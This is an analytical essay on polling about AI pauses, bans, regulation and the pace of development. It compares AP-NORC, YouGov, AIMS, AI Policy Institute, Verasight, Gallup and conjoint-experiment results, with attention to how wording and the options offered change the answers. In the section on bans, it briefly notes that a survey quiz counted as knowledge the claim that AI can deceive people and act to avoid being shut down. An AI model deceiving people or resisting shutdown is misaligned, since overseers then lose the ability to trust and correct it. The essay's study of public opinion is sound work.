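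Regulation is the least specific demand, since it can mean almost any binding rule, including safety tests, labels and liability for damage. Many such rules would not change the pace of development. A slowdown also does not require regulation, because companies could slow down on their own, as some of their leaders proposed in September 2026.

### Judging the pace

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The question did not mention a policy, so people who answered "too fast" may have had in mind a new law, a more careful industry or no remedy at all. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to take over his route and that he could do nothing to control AI. Someone in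 his position could think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular plan to slow it.

News reports can blur the difference between thinking AI is developing too fast and wanting it slowed. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of those 60 and older think the technology "should be slowed". The Associated Press reports the same age gap on whether AI is developing too fast. Pointer therefore seems to have presented an opinion about AI's pace as support for slowing it, probably unintentionally.

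People can also think AI is advancing fast without thinking it is advancing too fast. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI gathers speed by itself once it gets going, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". She could have given the same answer as the majority in Quinnipiac's poll and still told AP-NORC that the pace was "about right".

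Some people support slowing AI without calling its pace too fast. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 for the AI safety supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 percent thought the pace of AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought it was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were not sure. Yet 71 percent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development".

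The 49 percent figure for people who thought AI was developing too fast is a share of all respondents, while the 71 percent figure for support for the regulation leaves out those with no opinion on it. This difference can't easily account for the gap, because the regulation's supporters were the larger group unless at least about 31 percent of respondents had no opinion on it. Some of the extra supporters may have been unsure about the pace and preferred to be careful. Others may have agreed with the statement simply because it was put to them.

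Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute the same year, 72 percent of voters favoured slowing AI down and 8 percent favoured speeding it up. The 72 percent isn't directly comparable with the 49 percent in AIMS, because voters in the YouGov poll were choosing a direction, while AIMS respondents were judging the current speed. When the AI Policy Institute's question was worded in more detail, support for slowing down was again 72 percent, but the share for speeding up rose from 8 to 15 percent and the share choosing neither fell from 20 to 13 percent.

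### Regulating and slowing

In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Seventy percent said yes, 21 percent said no and 9 percent didn't know. Only 51 percent of the same sample supported a six-month pause on some AI research, so at least 19 percent of adults supported such regulation but not the pause.

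In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, 16 points more than said AI was developing too fast. At least 16 percent therefore wanted control without objecting to the pace. Calling a goal important is easier than supporting a particular law, because it involves no trade-offs and almost nobody opposes the goal. About half of adults also said promoting technological innovation was highly important, so at least 14 percent held that view and thought AI was developing too fast.

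Distrust of AI companies may explain why regulation is more popular than slowing down. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust the companies to regulate themselves, while 72 percent wanted AI slowed down. People can want someone other than the developer to check a model before its release without wanting fewer models.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 AIMS data to look for the attitudes behind these demands. They distinguished "soft" regulation, such as slowing development, from "strong" regulation, such as banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government more, or saw more risk in AI, were more likely to support both kinds. Those who trusted AI companies and the technology were less likely to support restrictions. So support for a slowdown depends partly on who would carry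 it out. Respondents trusted governments less than any other part of the AI ecosystem they were asked about, including companies and engineers, but most still supported regulation, perhaps because they thought a weak regulator was better than none.

The most recent evidence is a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September and described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents generally wanted AI development slowed, but "very few" wanted it stopped completely. More thought the government should restrict AI than thought it should promote it, and respondents saw managing AI as a responsibility shared by the government and the companies. The survey began four days after Amodei called for slower progress and two days after Trump rejected the idea, so slowing down was already prominent in the news.

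Most respondents also said the United States must develop AI faster than China does. This is compatible with wanting to slow down, because the United States could keep its lead if both countries halved their pace. But the two demands could conflict if the United States slowed down and China did not. The results do not show which demand people would give up in that case.

CBS News attributes the reluctance to stop AI to the perceived need to compete and hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs. That is plausible, but CBS appears to have inferred it from answers to separate questions. Respondents could also have been reluctant because they use AI at work, or because stopping it completely sounded impossible.

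Concern about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Some of them may therefore want limits on how employers use AI rather than on how quickly laboratories train the next model. A poll with only a general question about restricting AI will group them with people who fear losing control of it. Other poll questions cover only what companies should do, so they don't show whether people support a government slowdown. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if it took longer, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The only other option was for companies to move fast and accept errors.

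### A pause with conditions

From 30 July to 4 August 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause in AI development. It told them that some experts had suggested halting work on AI that does most tasks better than people, until there were stronger rules. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives these results.

| Answer | Share of adults |
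|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

In total, 67 percent supported the pause and 16 percent opposed it. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one. Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed the pause, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by two to one, a lead far too large to be due to sampling chance.

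The result still needs careful interpretation, because respondents were told that experts supported the pause but not that any opposed it. The proposal was also narrower than Verasight's headline. "More powerful" describes almost every new model, but respondents considered only systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. They also had to guess how long the pause would last. Supporters who expected Congress to pass an AI law within a year were backing a short pause, while those who expected it never to pass one were backing something close to a ban. The word "temporary" favours the first interpretation.

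Two months later, the Future of Life Institute paid for a survey that asked about a stricter condition. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it was proven safe. They answered online between 29 September and 5 October, some after a text message and others through a panel. Proof of safety is much harder to define than the passage of regulations, so this pause might last far longer than the one in Verasight's question. Support was about the same in both surveys, perhaps because few people thought about how either pause would end.

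Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both that and the immediate pause, though the two can't happen at once. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have supported each proposal separately as a way of calling for caution.

Answers from people who work in AI and machine learning support the second explanation. Fifty-two percent of them supported unrestricted development, and even more supported heavily regulated development. Some must have supported both, even though the two policies are incompatible. The sample of these workers was probably small, so the 52 percent is a rough estimate. The result is still a good reason not to assume that people who support one proposal prefer it to the others.

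Polls by Verasight and the Future of Life Institute found majority support for a conditional pause. Both organizations finished their interviews before the incidents of summer 2026, so the results don't show whether support has grown since.

### The six-month pause of 2023

Several pollsters asked about the six-month pause proposed in the open letter within weeks of its publication, so their polls are unusually useful for studying the effect of wording. YouGov randomly split its sample into three groups. One heard only the question, another heard the supporters' case first, and the third heard both sides.

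The AIMS supplement then used YouGov's question about the letter. The question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The supplement also included a version with the critics' argument that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report the result for each version.

| Survey | What respondents heard first | Support for the pause |
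|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | No arguments | 58% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Supporters' case | 61% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Both sides | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Both sides, with "some" leaders in favour | 51% |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July 2023 | Supporters' case | 69.1% |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July 2023 | Critics' case | 65.9% |

Support ranges from 51 to 69 percent, but the lowest and highest figures come from different surveys, with different panels, dates and answer options, so the 18-point gap cannot be attributed to wording alone. Only comparisons within one survey can isolate the effect of wording, and those show much smaller differences.

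YouGov's is the best test because it assigned people to its three groups at random, so the groups should have been alike except for chance differences. Their results differ by at most three points. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4.3 points, so the arguments may have had no effect. YouGov concluded that wording mattered little, at least among the versions it tried.

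In AIMS, replacing the supporters' case with the critics' case reduced support by 3.2 points. This comparison is weaker than YouGov's because both versions appeared in the same questionnaire. People who had just supported a six-month pause may have wanted to be consistent when asked nearly the same question again, which would hide some of the argument's effect. Still, a very persuasive critics' case should have lowered support by more than three points.

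Surveys can produce different results even when their wording is nearly the same. AIMS took the supporters' version of its question from YouGov but found support about eight points higher. The gap was wider on regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether people favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 percent were in favour and 41 percent against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70 percent in favour and 21 percent against. Sampling error accounts for about four points of the 15-point difference in support.

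Some of that difference could be a real change in opinion, since GPT-4 and the open letter both appeared between the two polls. Some may come from who answered, because Rethink Priorities used volunteers from an online panel. Nearly the same question gave results 15 points apart in different surveys, while YouGov's three versions gave results only three points apart within a single survey.

That makes it hard to know whether Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov because its framing was more neutral. YouGov's both-sides version is the closest comparison, with 60 percent for the pause, 21 percent against and 19 percent taking neither side. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent for, 25 percent against, 20 percent neutral and 4 percent who didn't know. Among those who took a side, support was 74 percent in YouGov's survey and 67 percent in Rethink Priorities'. Leaving out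 people without a position therefore narrows the gap from nine points to about seven. The remaining gap could come from the word "some", the stronger statement of the opposing case, the panel or the weighting method, and the two polls can't be used to separate these causes.

However, these experiments tested only mild changes. YouGov asked about the same proposal in every version, a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", so respondents could imagine whichever kinds they liked least. Naming a familiar product, or explaining how the government would enforce the pause, might have changed support much more than adding an argument did.

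General attitudes to AI are a better guide to who opposed the pause. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. Support was higher among people who worried more about AI or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. At least some answers therefore reflected beliefs about AI that people already held, even if they had never considered a six-month pause.

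### Agreeing with opposite statements

The AIMS pause questions do not test for acquiescence. One gave the supporters' case and the other the critics', but both ended by asking whether people would support or oppose the same pause. Someone who says yes to everything would support it both times, and would be hard to tell apart from a firm supporter whichever argument came first.

AIMS included two opposite statements about regulation. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71 percent agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37 percent agreed that they opposed it. These figures add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent agreed with both statements if the same people had opinions on both.

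The two statements also allow a rough correction for people's tendency to agree with statements put to them. Support was 71 percent by the favourable statement and at most 63 percent by the opposing one, since 37 percent of those with an opinion agreed that they were against the regulation. The tendency to agree raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the average, 67 percent, is probably a better estimate than either. The opposite statements in Eom and colleagues' survey suggest a correction of about the same size.

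Acquiescence may not be the whole explanation. The statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" is awkward because it is effectively a double negative. People who read it quickly may have seen "slows down AI" and agreed because they wanted that. The correction works about equally well in either case, because both errors inflate agreement with the opposing statement. A clear majority of those with an opinion supported slowing AI through regulation in 2023, but the figure of seven in ten is a little too high.

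### What people would ban

The best-known figures on bans also come from AIMS. Anthis and colleagues report that 62.9 percent of respondents supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than humans. AGI usually means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Sixty-four percent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI.

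These percentages leave out people with no opinion, and both statements began with "I support". The survey had no statement opposing a ban, so we don't know how many people would have agreed with one. If acquiescence raised support for a ban on smarter-than-human AGI by four points, as it seems to have done for regulation, the adjusted figure would be about 59 percent of those with an opinion.

It is also unclear what respondents thought they were banning. The survey deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" undefined to measure how people understood the terms. Thirty-four percent believed that AGI already existed, and 24 percent believed that superintelligence did, whereas AI specialists in 2023 were mostly arguing about systems that nobody had built. For these respondents, a ban might have meant withdrawing a current product, stopping its successors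 or something else.

Support was even higher for other global bans in the supplement. About 70 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 71 percent on AI-enhanced humans and 72 percent on robot-human hybrids. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* suggests that the last two results might reflect a general feeling that all advanced AI is risky. The figures fit that explanation, since few respondents can have thought carefully about policy on hybrids. Such a feeling is still a real attitude that lawmakers may reasonably consider, but it doesn't show that voters would support a particular bill.

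The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey gave respondents much more information. They read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The examples included scientific discoveries far beyond the ability of human researchers, new technologies, plans that could outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war, AI that improves itself, solutions to centuries-old mathematical and philosophical problems, and better coordination of systems such as global shipping. Respondents then read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Finally, they read that proponents of superhuman AI expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

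This description is fairly balanced for an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence. It gives both sides, and most of its examples sound impressive rather than frightening. The part about months or weeks is the most alarming, and the description includes no equally specific reassurance.

After the description, 67 percent of respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. At least 33 percent therefore accepted both reasons.

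Bryson Gillette classed 64 percent of respondents as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. This group combines the 30 percent who said it should never be developed with the roughly 34 percent who wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen percent were "bought in" and wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 16 percent were "ambiguous".

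The 64 percent may be so close to the 63 percent who supported a ban in AIMS two years earlier because both figures include people who want superhuman AI only after it is proven safe. They can support a ban today because nobody has that proof, but AIMS gave them no way to say that the ban should be lifted later. If their view was as common in 2023 as in 2025, roughly half of those who supported the AIMS ban would have accepted the technology under the right conditions, and only about three in ten adults would have supported a permanent ban.

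CBS News' finding that "very few" want AI stopped also fits these results. Its respondents were considering AI as a whole, including the medical uses that many of them hoped for. People can oppose a ban on all AI and still support one on AI that would surpass them at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute's respondents made a smaller distinction. Fifty-six percent were "not bought in" to expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals, compared with 64 percent for superhuman AI. About 12 percent of all adults wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it was safe but did not take that position on expert-level AI.

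The share who want to go ahead with expert-level AI is less certain. Bryson Gillette's summary gives it as just under one in ten, but the firm's detailed results show 17 percent. The summary is probably wrong, because the higher figure appears in two separate breakdowns. If so, campaigners who quote the summary would understate support for development by almost half.

The survey also links caution to knowledge. Among people who scored highest on a 16-question quiz about what AI can do, 72 percent were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. This does not necessarily mean that informing the public would increase support for a ban, because the quiz partly measured belief in AI's dangers. It gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which is a specific reason to be cautious. The effect of knowledge also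 appears to depend on how pollsters measure it. People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were more favourable to unrestricted development, with 46 percent in support.

Finally, people can want a ban without expecting it to succeed. In the same survey, 67 percent of adults thought superhuman AI would be developed, and only 23 percent thought that government or technical limits would prevent it. At least some of the people who never want superhuman AI must therefore expect it anyway, or have no idea whether it will come. They may have supported a ban because they thought it was right, without considering how anyone would enforce it. The Sentience Institute intended to repeat its survey periodically (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). Repeating the 2023 questions on bans would show whether support has changed, but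 a question about enforcement would reveal more about how firm that support is.

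## How the options offered change the answer

When a pollster asks whether people support a ban on powerful AI, each respondent has to imagine what would happen without one. Someone who pictures no rules has a good reason to say yes, while someone who pictures strict safety tests may see no need for a ban. The pollster can remove this uncertainty by naming the alternative, but the answer then depends heavily on which one is named. A majority can prefer a policy to one alternative but reject it when offered a more attractive one.

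### Three policies, two at a time

The clearest example is a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of three questions, each offering a choice between two of the same three policies. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies' most advanced models would have to meet safety and security standards and have guardrails against extreme risks. The "ban", really a conditional pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

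| Options offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

The three results form a consistent ranking. Guardrails come first, since they beat both rivals. The ban comes second and no regulation last.

The ban won 63 percent of voters against no regulation and 21 percent against guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent (63 − 21) chose the ban in the first but not in the second, give or take roughly four points for sampling error. The AI Policy Institute (2026) says it used split samples for some questions, but its detailed tables list 1,007 respondents for each of these pairings, which indicates that the same people answered both.

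At least two-thirds of the ban's supporters (42 of 63 percentage points) therefore stopped choosing it when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. Some of them may have become unsure rather than choosing guardrails, but only 13 percent of the sample was unsure in that pairing. So at least 29 percent of voters preferred guardrails to the ban and the ban to no regulation.

The institute never asked people to choose among all three policies at once. If it had, and people had answered consistently with their choices in the pairings, guardrails would have won easily. At least 44 percent (78 + 66 − 100) chose guardrails in both pairings that included them. The ban could have won at most 21 percent, because anyone who ranks it first also prefers it to guardrails, and the option of no regulation could have won at most 8 percent.

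Real answers from the same people in the same week can show either a majority for a ban or little support for one, depending on which options the question offers. A campaigner can get the majority by leaving out the option of guardrails, and an opponent can make the ban look unpopular by leaving out the option of no regulation.

In its report, the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent support for a ban as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition. That fits most of the ban's supporters, though about one in five voters preferred a ban even to mandatory standards. The choice between a ban and no regulation is also realistic. If Congress can't agree on standards, voters who would have preferred them may still have to decide whether a ban is better than nothing.

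The pairing also affects which groups seem to disagree. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men chose the ban, as did 74 percent of people aged 65 and over and 53 percent of those aged 35 to 49. When the choice was between a ban and guardrails, 21 percent of both men and women chose the ban, as did between 19 and 24 percent of every age group. Many of the men who chose no regulation were probably avoiding the ban, since 26 percent of men chose no regulation over the ban and only 10 percent chose it over guardrails.

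Education shows the opposite pattern. Among both college graduates and other voters, 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation, but 13 percent of graduates and 25 percent of other voters chose the ban over guardrails. A poll that offered only the first choice would not have shown this difference.

### How the survey described each option

Guardrails may have been so popular partly because the question made them sound effective. It named two dangers, AI that helps to create bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and described guardrails as preventing both. It didn't mention any drawbacks or chance of failure. If standards could reliably keep AI under control, few people would see a need for a ban. Much of the argument for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to write such standards, and respondents had to think of that objection themselves.

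The description of no regulation was much less appealing and mentioned no benefit, such as faster innovation or cheaper products. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three pairings contains no counterargument.

Three other questions in the survey gave a reason for the lighter approach: it would help American companies develop AI quickly, it would avoid red tape, or companies understand the technology best. Between 19 and 24 percent chose the lighter approach in these questions, compared with the 8 percent who chose no regulation over guardrails. The policies also differed, so the added reasons can't explain all of the difference. The stricter approach still won each time by at least 38 points.

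Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. If the published numbering follows the order of the questionnaire, respondents had already read the statement that powerful AI carries "a serious risk of losing control", and 84 percent had agreed that Congress should address it. That would probably have reduced support for the no-regulation option in the pairings that followed. It is less clear whether guardrails or the ban would have gained more when respondents chose between those two.

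Eighty-two percent agreed with another statement in the same group, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 61 percent therefore agreed with this condition but did not choose the ban over guardrails, which shows that agreement with a statement can reveal little about what people would choose. Their answers may still be consistent, because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many far less intelligent than humans, and some people may have thought that guardrails would enforce the same condition.

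The option listed second won all three pairings. The institute doesn't say whether it rotated the order, but the order is unlikely to explain the results. In a much larger online experiment on AI regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that respondents chose the first of two proposals 55.8 percent of the time. A similar bias here would have hurt the winning options, and it would have been far too small to reverse a result of 66 to 21.

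The sample is a more serious limitation. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels from Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey samples, and panel members may be less willing than other voters to ban a technology. Such a bias would affect the percentages more than the shift between two questions answered by the same people. In 2023, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and found similar results, but YouGov also uses volunteers, so the check could have missed a bias common to both.

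The institute supports regulation, which is a reason for extra caution about the result that helps its case most, from the question that set guardrails against no regulation. Its finding that standards beat a ban by three to one would not help a campaign for prohibition, but it does suit a report that presents mandatory standards as the sensible majority position. The institute deserves credit for publishing the full wording of its questions, which lets readers judge how much the phrasing favoured each option.

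### The same ban on data centres

The survey used the same design for data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Two questions included an identically worded option to ban new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on their AI systems, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose guardrails.

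At least 19 percent of voters therefore dropped the local ban once guardrails were available. That is at least one-third of its supporters, compared with two-thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. Opposition to data centres was probably harder to shift because the guardrails addressed concerns about safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not those about electricity bills, water or noise. A promise about household electricity bills might have won over more opponents than a rule about bioweapons did.

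The AI Policy Institute claims in a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, that a data centre with guardrails draws majority support. But 47 percent chose it over the ban, and its nine-point lead was only slightly larger than chance could produce, given the survey's published margin of error.

The majority comes from a third question, in which 73 percent preferred data centres with guardrails to data centres with no AI rules. The only way to avoid choosing a data centre was to say they weren't sure. At least 11 percent of voters (73 + 38 − 100) chose the regulated data centre in this question and the ban in the other. In effect, the supporters counted in the press release include these voters, who would have kept data centres out of their community.

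### Adding a cost to each option

Some pollsters make the choice harder by stating the downside of each option. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, rather than move quickly and make mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that most people in every generation chose the slow option, including 91 percent of baby boomers, 77 percent of Generation X, 63 percent of millennials and 74 percent of Generation Z. The pollster surveyed 2,123 adults that May, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*.

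Both options had a drawback, but the slow one also included getting AI right the first time, which taking longer can't guarantee. People who think companies learn fastest by releasing products and correcting them had no suitable answer, because the question assumed that moving slowly prevents the mistakes that moving quickly causes.

Gallup asked a different version of the question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.

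The word "maintain" favors the cautious option because it suggests that adequate rules already exist and that the other option would remove them. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so some respondents may have had protections for personal data in mind and given little thought to advanced AI.

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, offered a choice between more government oversight and faster AI progress. Fifty-four percent said more oversight was more important, even if progress was slower. Twenty-three percent preferred faster progress even with less oversight, and 23 percent were unsure. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, the option for rapid progress included a reason, staying ahead of countries like China. About two in ten voters chose it, while about eight in ten favoured careful development to manage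 risks.

| Poll | Cautious option | Cautious | Fast | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Maintain safety and data security rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios (Harris), May 2025 | Go slowly and get it right the first time | 77% | 23% | none reported |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | More government oversight | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | about 80% | about 20% | none reported |

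Part of the gap between these results comes from people with no firm view. Among those who chose a side, the cautious option wins 90 percent in Gallup's poll, 77 percent in the Harris poll and 70 percent in Demand Progress's. Much of the remaining 20-point gap between Gallup and Demand Progress probably reflects the difference between keeping rules and adding government oversight, since many Americans who are wary of AI don't trust the government either. Differences between the samples may also contribute.

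Demand Progress also asked the same adults, without mentioning any drawback, whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Seventy-six percent said yes, so at least 22 percent of adults supported that requirement but did not choose more oversight when it came with slower progress. Some may have objected to the delay and others to the government's role.

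None of these polls specifies how long the delay would be. A person might accept waiting three extra months for a new cancer drug but refuse to wait ten years, and the phrase "even if it means slower AI progress" covers both. This may be why so many people choose caution and still want the United States to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent held that view and also preferred keeping the rules. The wording also presents caution and speed as a trade-off, which may or may not exist.

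### Choosing between random proposals

Each option in these polls combines several features. Guardrails came with a promise to prevent bioweapons, and fast development came with mistakes, so it is hard to know which feature people were choosing. A conjoint experiment measures the effect of each feature by combining features at random into proposals and seeing which ones people choose.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally, which made eight possible proposals.

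Respondents saw two proposals side by side, chose one and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each group of three choices, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Because the software assigned the features at random, proposals aimed at safety were no more likely than others to be international or led by governments. Any consistent difference in how often people chose the safety proposals must come from the aim itself.

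The researchers report each feature's effect as a marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over all combinations of the other features. If people saw 1,000 proposals aimed at safety and chose 563 of them, the marginal mean for safety would be 0.563. Since respondents chose one proposal from every pair, a feature they ignored would have a marginal mean of about 0.5.

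The marginal means were about 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap and the 54-point gap in the Harris poll measure different things, partly because many pairs in the experiment gave people no choice between safety and innovation. The smaller gap therefore does not show that the preference for caution nearly disappears in a careful experiment.

The software never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each had seven possible partners, and three of those had the same aim. In about 43 percent of pairs (3/7), both proposals therefore aimed at safety or both aimed at innovation. When both aimed at safety, respondents had to choose one safety proposal and reject the other, which gives an average of 0.5 however much they cared about safety. If p is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

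0.563 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × p)

and p is about 0.61. When safety and innovation really competed, safety won by about 61 to 39, a gap of 22 points.

That is still much narrower than 77 to 23, and there are other reasons not to compare them directly. Most pairs of proposals with different aims also differed in at least one other feature. Someone who preferred safety might have chosen an innovation proposal because governments would develop it instead of technology firms. The experiment also didn't mention mistakes or delays. It tested views on the purpose of a regulation, not the speed of development, so a person could choose the safety proposal without expecting it to slow anything down.

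The 61 percent is also a share of choices, while the 77 percent is a share of people. The 61 percent could reflect a slight preference for safety across the whole population or a strong one in a minority. For example, safety would win 61 percent of the choices in which the aims differed if 22 percent of respondents always chose it and the other 78 percent ignored the aim. Careless answers would also pull the figure towards an even split, and about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Leaving them out strengthened the results only slightly, so inattention is probably not the main reason for the small gap.

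The experiment is good for comparing the features with one another. On average, whether a regulation was for safety or innovation affected people's choices about four times as much as either who developed it or whether it was international. Based on the published estimates, people would choose even a national safety proposal from technology firms in about 53 percent of its matchups, and an international innovation proposal from governments in about 47 percent.

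People who preferred safety did not necessarily oppose innovation. Proposals aimed at safety averaged about 4.7 out of 7, and those aimed at innovation averaged about 4.5, also above the midpoint of 4.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also favored safety, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in 100, and the study's threshold was five. The gap was significant without the survey weights. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence of a preference for safety, and not good evidence that there is none.

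Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. Safety affected choices by about 12 points overall, but its effect was 8.5 points smaller among the elite than among the others. The effect of giving authority to a government rather than a company was 8.6 points larger among the elite.

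The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gap may partly reflect nationality. Forty-eight percent of the Indian sample counted as high-income, compared with 13 percent of the American sample, so the elite group probably included many people from India, where the preference for safety was weaker. But if the gap also exists within countries, officials and executives who judge public opinion by their colleagues will tend to underestimate how much other people want safety to come first.

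## How arguments and messages change opinion

A pollster can turn a majority for a ban into a minority by changing the options. Researchers can also keep the question the same and change what people read beforehand. They randomly assign respondents to read one message, another message or nothing, then ask everyone the question, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from what they read. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, distorts these results less than those of an ordinary poll, because it raises agreement in every group and mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from another's.

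### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the debate about existential risk often say that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents the claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms. The paper questions whether the effects exist, whether talk of existential risk causes them and whether they would lead to distraction.

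Much of that dispute is about lawmakers and companies, but survey researchers can test part of the claim by checking whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run on the Prolific panel between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, three groups read five headlines and opening passages about AI. One group's were about threats to humanity's survival, another's about present harms, and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

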